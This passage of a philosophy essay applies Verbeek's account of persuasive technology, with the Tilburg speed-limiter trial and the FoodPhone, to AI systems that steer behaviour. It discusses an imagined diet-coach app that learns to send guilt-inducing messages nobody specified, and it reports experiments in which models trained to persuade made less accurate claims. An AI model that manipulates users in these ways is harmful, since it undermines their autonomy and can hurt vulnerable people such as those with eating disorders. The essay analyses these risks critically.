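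The trial ran in Tilburg from October 1999 to October 2000, with twenty cars and a bus, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*. Satellite positioning told each car whether it was in a zone of 30, 50 or 80 km/h, and the system reduced the fuel supply when the car exceeded the limit. The driver could overrule it with an emergency button. In *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, Katteler (2005) reports what the car drivers thought. Six groups of twenty people, all from one district, each used the cars for six weeks. The researchers randomly assigned households to the test group or to a comparison group of neighbours, and also questioned people elsewhere in Tilburg and in other towns in the province.

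Recorded support for the limiter among the test drivers fell from 84% before the trial to 73% shortly before they received their cars and 65% while they were driving them, then rose to 68% two months afterwards. Katteler argues that publicity in the district had inflated the first figure. He puts the true starting point at 54%, the level among people from outside the district, which would mean that support rose.

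But the neighbours, who never drove the cars, ended up about as favourable as the test drivers. Information about the system and sharing the road with the cars seem to have been enough to win them over. Among the test drivers, 58% said they had come to appreciate the limiter more and 15% less, but 48% of the neighbours also said they had come to appreciate it more.

Katteler also asked whether people saw speeding as a problem. After using the system, 24% of the test drivers supported it and thought speeding was a problem. Another 41% supported it without being much concerned about speeding. Katteler calls this second kind of support "opportunistic acceptance" and considers it less stable.

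These results give Verbeek some support. The drivers' approval of the limiter lasted after they had returned to ordinary cars and no longer needed to make the best of it, so they had probably not just resigned themselves to it. But his kind of freedom requires people to think about an influence and decide what to make of it, and approval does not show that they did. Many of the opportunistic supporters may just have found the system comfortable. The drivers also had an emergency button and knew they would return the car after six weeks, whereas a permanent legal requirement might not offer a button or an end date.

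SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, lists the trial among studies in which average speed and variation in speed fell. This fits the report of quieter driving, but a limiter would also slow down a driver who hated it. It would be more useful to know how often people pressed the button and whether they drove more slowly after the limiter was removed.

### What users and designers answer for

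Verbeek distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. Someone who causes harm by accident or under coercion is only causally responsible, because moral responsibility requires acting freely and consciously. He argues that because devices affect people's freedom and intentions, neither the person nor the device is the "ultimate cause" of an action, and responsibility is distributed between them.

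Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, in a passage that Verbeek quotes in his 2014 chapter, object that if the idea that people and things share moral agency were taken literally, a court would have to imprison a murderer together with the pistol. Verbeek replies that people and things play different roles, and that recognising the pistol's role does not mean blaming it. In practice, then, he divides moral responsibility between users and designers, although devices also contribute to what happens.

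Users should find out how a device shapes their intentions, experiment with it and watch how it changes their habits. They should also ask what kind of people they want to be, for example whether they want to be people who leave most elderly care to walls that detect cries for help.

Designers should anticipate side effects, changing or abandoning the design if necessary, and take care over any influence they build in on purpose. Side effects are hard to anticipate. Verbeek notes that low-energy light bulbs increased energy use because people put them in gardens and sheds they had previously left dark. An EconoMeter may save fuel but also lead drivers to think they are doing enough for the environment, when they could have taken the train. *Morality in Design* recommends that designers systematically imagine how people will use a product, and admits that they cannot foresee everything.

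The FoodPhone is a good test because Verbeek finds nothing wrong with its purpose or its methods of persuasion. But a user who has to photograph every meal may become fixated on calories, and the device could worsen an existing eating disorder. Verbeek asks whether an obese user who develops anorexia in this way is responsible for it, but does not answer directly.

Jacobs discusses a similar case, in which an imaginary user, Elisa, uses a real calorie-counting app, MyFitnessPal. Elisa has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories through excessive exercise. The app rewards users with badges and lets them compare their achievements with those of others. Jacobs cites research finding that many people with eating disorders use the app and believe that it contributes to their symptoms. Their belief gives designers good reason to expect some harm, though it does not prove that the app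 causes any.

Elisa's case exposes a weakness in Verbeek's idea of user responsibility. He asks users to keep a critical distance from the device, but someone obsessed with calories may be unable to keep that distance from a calorie counter. Designers can leave out the badges and comparisons, so they bear more of the responsibility.

However, Verbeek does not want to leave everything to designers, because some devices imply a view of the good life. The Persuasive Mirror would have strongly discouraged how the singer Jim Morrison or the Dutch rock musician Herman Brood lived. Its warnings imply that a long, careful life is better than a shorter, more enjoyable one. In a liberal democracy, people normally decide this for themselves, and Verbeek expects that a law forcing them to exercise more and drink less would cause great consternation. A device can push them in the same direction without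 any public decision. He therefore wants democratic procedures to shape such technologies and citizens to understand how devices influence them.

*Morality in Design* borrows an idea from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who plays on the Latin word *res*, which could mean both a thing and a gathering. Technologies would become things around which people gather to discuss their concerns. Verbeek does not describe the procedures for this, so it remains open who takes part, at what stage of the design, and who makes the final decision.

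A vote would not make the mirror neutral either, since a cautious majority could impose its idea of a good life on everyone else. Public control also seems less urgent for a mirror that people buy for their own bathroom and can take down than for a system in a hospital ward or care home, where the people it influences may have had no say in installing it and cannot easily leave.

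## How far the ideas fit AI systems that steer behaviour

In 2008 Verbeek left Ihde's background relation unchanged. He revised it in 2019 with Ciano Aydin and Margoth González Woge, because sensors and networked software were making the background much more active. Their revision starts from two criticisms of postphenomenology that draw on a 2015 essay by the philosopher Diane Michelfelder.

One criticism is that the school concentrates on a single person using a single device. This suits glasses or a thermometer, but in a smart building the sensors, locks and software form a network, and people live inside it rather than use it. The other criticism is that the school always starts from the human side, examining how a person is directed at the world through a device and neglecting how the surroundings are directed at the person. Michelfelder had pointed out that such systems work below the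 threshold of everyday experience, so a careful description of what the occupants notice would miss them.

The three authors therefore developed the immersion relation, a concept that Verbeek had applied to smart environments in 2014:

human ↔ technology/world

The slash, which joined technology to the human body in the 2008 paper, here joins technology to the surroundings, and the double arrow means that people and surroundings are directed at each other. Ihde's background relation also places technology in the surroundings, but an ordinary air conditioner runs the same way whoever is in the room. The authors treat the difference as a matter of how interactive the technology is, so there is no sharp boundary. A lamp with a motion sensor would be somewhere in between.

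The main example is a home for elderly people in which chips in the residents' clothes determine which doors open. Residents with Alzheimer's disease can move freely inside but cannot leave, which keeps them from getting lost. The building detects each resident only as the wearer of a particular chip and responds accordingly. The doors also help determine whom residents meet and what they can do together, so the system affects their relations with other people as well as with the house.

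The example shows what the double arrow adds, but it also brings back an old ambiguity between intentionality as selectivity and intentionality as purpose. The paper attributes both "perceptual" and "actional" intentionality to such systems, and says that a home can lock doors intentionally. Detecting a chip is the kind of selectivity Verbeek had already found in a sound recorder. Locking a door intentionally sounds like having a purpose, and the purpose here belongs to whoever decided which chips open which doors. The locked door also counts as coercion under Verbeek's own 2009 classification, and someone with advanced dementia may never be able to develop a relation to it.

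### An AI diet coach

An imaginary AI successor to the FoodPhone can serve as a test case for the schemes. It is a diet-coaching phone app that classifies photographs of meals, stores past conversations and adapts its advice to the user.

The classification is a composite relation. The app is directed at the meal, and the user is directed at what the app registers, say a lentil curry of 550 calories. The camera records only the surface of the food, so it can miss two spoonfuls of oil in the sauce. The classifier then sorts the picture into categories learned from training data, and it may misclassify a regional dish that was rare in those data as a more familiar one. Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, replaces "world" with "dataset" in Ihde's schemes, because an algorithm works on data that people assume to represent the world accurately. This seems half right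 for the coach, since the training data determine the categories but the user still wants to know about the curry on the table.

When the user asks the app whether pizza is all right on Friday, the app becomes something to talk to, and the user has an alterity relation with it. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, argue that people carry habits such as greetings and politeness over into conversations with ChatGPT, although it runs on the same devices they have used for years. A new relation can therefore arise without a new device, which is awkward for a school that has concentrated on material things.

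Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection “Postphenomenology in the Age of AI”*, asks whether AI systems are "quasi-others" in a more radical sense than earlier technologies. A more modest problem with the coach is that it doesn't fit the alterity relation alone. In that relation the rest of the world recedes into the background, but the conversation about pizza is also about Friday's dinner. The user relates to the coach as a conversation partner and, through it, to the food, so the alterity and composite relations occur together.

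The stored conversations add an arrow from the technology back to the user. The app may infer from them that the user skips breakfast, gives up after criticism and responds well to jokes, and it can word its advice accordingly. This two-way directedness belongs to immersion, but the user opens the app on purpose, and it has not merged with the kitchen. The 2019 revision does not settle whether the app counts as immersion, because its examples include websites with personalised search results, which people also visit deliberately. The most accurate formula for the app might be human ↔ (technology → world), but Verbeek has no such formula.

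The coach would fit the immersion relation better if it worked without anyone opening it. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) imagine a man called Utto whose home works this way. It monitors his blood glucose to predict dips in energy, rearranges his tasks to match, and uses a language model to phrase its feedback in ways that influence his mood. In their view, such a system works "upstream" of his choices by changing which options stand out to him.

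White and colleagues also propose that the system extends the body's own capacity to plan and adjust in advance. On this view, the boundary between Utto and his home keeps shifting, and a scheme that puts the person and the surroundings on opposite sides of an arrow cannot represent it. The proposal is more convincing for the glucose monitoring than for another of the home's functions, making frivolous online spending harder. There the system obstructs what Utto wants at that moment, so it is natural to describe the two as separate.

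It is also unclear how to describe cases where the app proposes the user's goals, for example by drafting the sentence "I want to cook at home four times a week", which the user accepts with a tap. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for such mixtures of human thinking and generative AI, which lie between what people intend by themselves and what an external tool does for them. Verbeek's wide 2009 sense of "hybrid" covers both this case and the driver with the EconoMeter, although the EconoMeter does not put the driver's intentions into words.

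### Language models as interpreters

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, argue that a language model does some of the interpreting that Ihde's hermeneutic relation leaves to the human being. The mercury in a thermometer expands, and only the person looking at it draws a conclusion. ChatGPT relates a prompt to what it acquired in training and generates an answer that fits. They write the relation as follows:

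I → ChatGPT → (Data-)World

They grant that the model does not understand text as people do. But they argue that it must make some kind of sense of the prompt, because its answers are meaningful enough for everyday use. In response to the objection that the model has no direct experience of the world, they say that people also learn from texts, and that bats and insects make sense of the world in ways that people do not share.

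The reply about texts is good, since a historian has no direct experience of the Middle Ages either. The comparison with animals is weaker, because a bat interprets echoes to feed itself and avoid obstacles, whereas it is not obvious what a language model has to gain or lose when it answers a question about soup. Current systems can turn pictures directly into numerical representations, contrary to Hongladarom and van der Vaeren's claim that the model always converts pictures into words at some point. A diet coach could therefore respond to features of a meal that nobody has labelled.

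One of their observations is useful whether or not the model's processing counts as interpretation. A prompt contains clues about the person who wrote it, such as their language and education, and the model can adapt its answer accordingly. Two people who photograph the same curry may therefore get different advice, whereas a thermometer shows everyone the same number. A user who takes the advice as a report on the curry alone is mistaken about what the coach responds to, like someone who takes a thermometer in full sun to show the air temperature.

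### Learned standards and the intentionality gap

The 2009 paper foresaw much of this, including personal profiles, anticipation and unnoticed influence. Later writers have mainly added detail about how closely such influence can be tailored to the individual. A cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert does so for every customer, but software can arrange the options differently for each visitor and change them again after each response. Faraoni calls this technique a "hypernudge", using the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term.

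Verbeek also assumed that designers program the standards by which a device assesses people, and that its design reflects their intentions. The EconoMeter fits this assumption, because engineers decided that it should show fuel consumption. But if the makers of the diet coach trained it to keep people logging their meals, the app might start sending some users a slightly disappointed message on Sunday evenings, because that works best on them. Nobody at the company would have decided to make people feel guilty, and perhaps nobody would know that the app was doing so.

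Verbeek did allow for unforeseen effects, such as people hanging low-energy bulbs in their gardens. But there only the bulb's use changed, whereas the coach itself behaves in ways its makers never specified.

Redaelli (2025) argues in *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* that as AI systems become more autonomous, it becomes harder to assign humans responsibility for what the systems do and to reconstruct how they arrive at their results. This makes it difficult to trace a system's intentionality back to the intentions of its developers and users, and Redaelli calls the distance between them the "intentionality gap". He proposes to call the behaviour of generative AI "preter-intentional", from the Latin for "beyond", because it incorporates human intentions but also goes beyond them. He denies that this is just another case of unintended consequences.

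Redaelli's example in *Dall’intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità* (2024) is the image generator Midjourney. The user types a description and can ask for changes, but cannot fully predict the picture. Programmers who want original content build such systems because the results are unpredictable. He uses this to argue against the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that a computer's intentionality is its functionality, which designers build in and users activate. On her view, people who release a system they do not fully understand are simply taking a risk.

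Johnson's position is stronger than Verbeek allows. People who throw dice also want a result they cannot predict, and nobody thinks this gives the dice an intentionality beyond theirs. A learning system differs from dice because its results are organised. The Sunday message reaches the right user at the right time and serves a goal, but that goal, to keep people logging their meals, came from the company. "Preter-intentional" therefore describes the means the system arrived at well, but not the end. The gap between what the company intended and what the system does also depends partly on what people know. If the company tested its messages and looked at the results, it might discover that they rely on guilt, and would then have to decide whether to keep using it.

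Italian criminal law uses the same word for offences whose outcome is graver than the offender intended, and the offender is still held responsible for them. Redaelli also wants people to remain responsible. In *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a "composite responsibility" that takes account of everyone involved, treats responsibility as shared, and includes interactions between machines. He assigns no moral or legal responsibility to the machines, which, as Verbeek also held, only help to shape what human beings are responsible for.

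The name is misleading because all the responsibility in the composite is human. The proposal does help investigators look beyond the last person who touched the system. If the diet coach exchanges data with a supermarket's ordering system and together they steer a user towards expensive ready meals, investigators following the proposal would trace the people behind both, but it gives them no way to divide the blame. Redaelli writes that human beings are solely responsible for the choice of training data. That is clear enough when a single organisation builds a tool from its own records, but the makers of the coach have probably adapted a language model that another company trained, and may have had no say in most of its data.

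### Experiments on persuasion

Randomised experiments give some indication of how much conversational AI can influence people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher with a GPT-4 that had this information than with a human who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 161%, so the size of this fairly well established advantage is uncertain.

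*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reported three much larger experiments in *Science* in December 2025. Their 76,977 participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation and model size had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

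Personalisation may thus matter less than the 2009 paper and the literature on hypernudges suggest, at least in a single conversation about politics. The results also narrow Redaelli's gap, since people chose the training and wrote the instructions that had the largest effects. The loss of accuracy is better evidence for him, because it came with methods meant to increase persuasion, and nobody had to ask for false claims to get them.

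Neither study can show whether the participants were free in Verbeek's sense, because both measured how far people's stated opinions moved. Someone who weighed the arguments and someone who fell for an invented statistic can end up with the same score. A diet coach would also try to change habits, over months rather than minutes. In a better test of Verbeek's account, researchers would explain to half of the users how the coach selects its messages and let them change the settings. The researchers could then see whether these users still followed the advice and still wanted it.

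### Wellner's map of risks and the European ban

Wellner wants lawmakers to classify the risks of AI by the relation between people and the system, because lists of products go out of date. For example, legislators had to amend the draft of the European Union's AI Act when ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. Wellner takes Ihde's four relations and reverses the arrow, so that it points from the algorithm to the person. Someone applying her map to the diet coach would look at the measurement of the user's body, the hidden grounds for the advice, conversation that leads towards a purchase, and data collection in which the user hardly counts. She adds political questions that build on a framework Verbeek published in 2020, such as which decisions others may base on data from someone's body.

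This is a useful checklist, since a new product will probably raise at least one of these concerns. As a description, the reversed arrow overstates how passive people are. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits* (2024), Wellner calls the new situation "relegation", a downgrading of human intentionality, but she also looks for ways people can play a more active role. Users of the coach already do this when they ask a question or reject a suggestion, and the double arrow of the immersion relation allows for it.

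The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. A guilt-inducing message on a Sunday evening would probably not do enough harm to count, but messages that pushed a user with an eating disorder to stop eating might. The distortion can be the technique's objective or only its effect, so the law does not depend entirely on what the makers wanted. But if a technique is neither subliminal nor deceptive, the ban applies only if it is purposefully manipulative, which is hard to establish when the system learned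 the technique in training.
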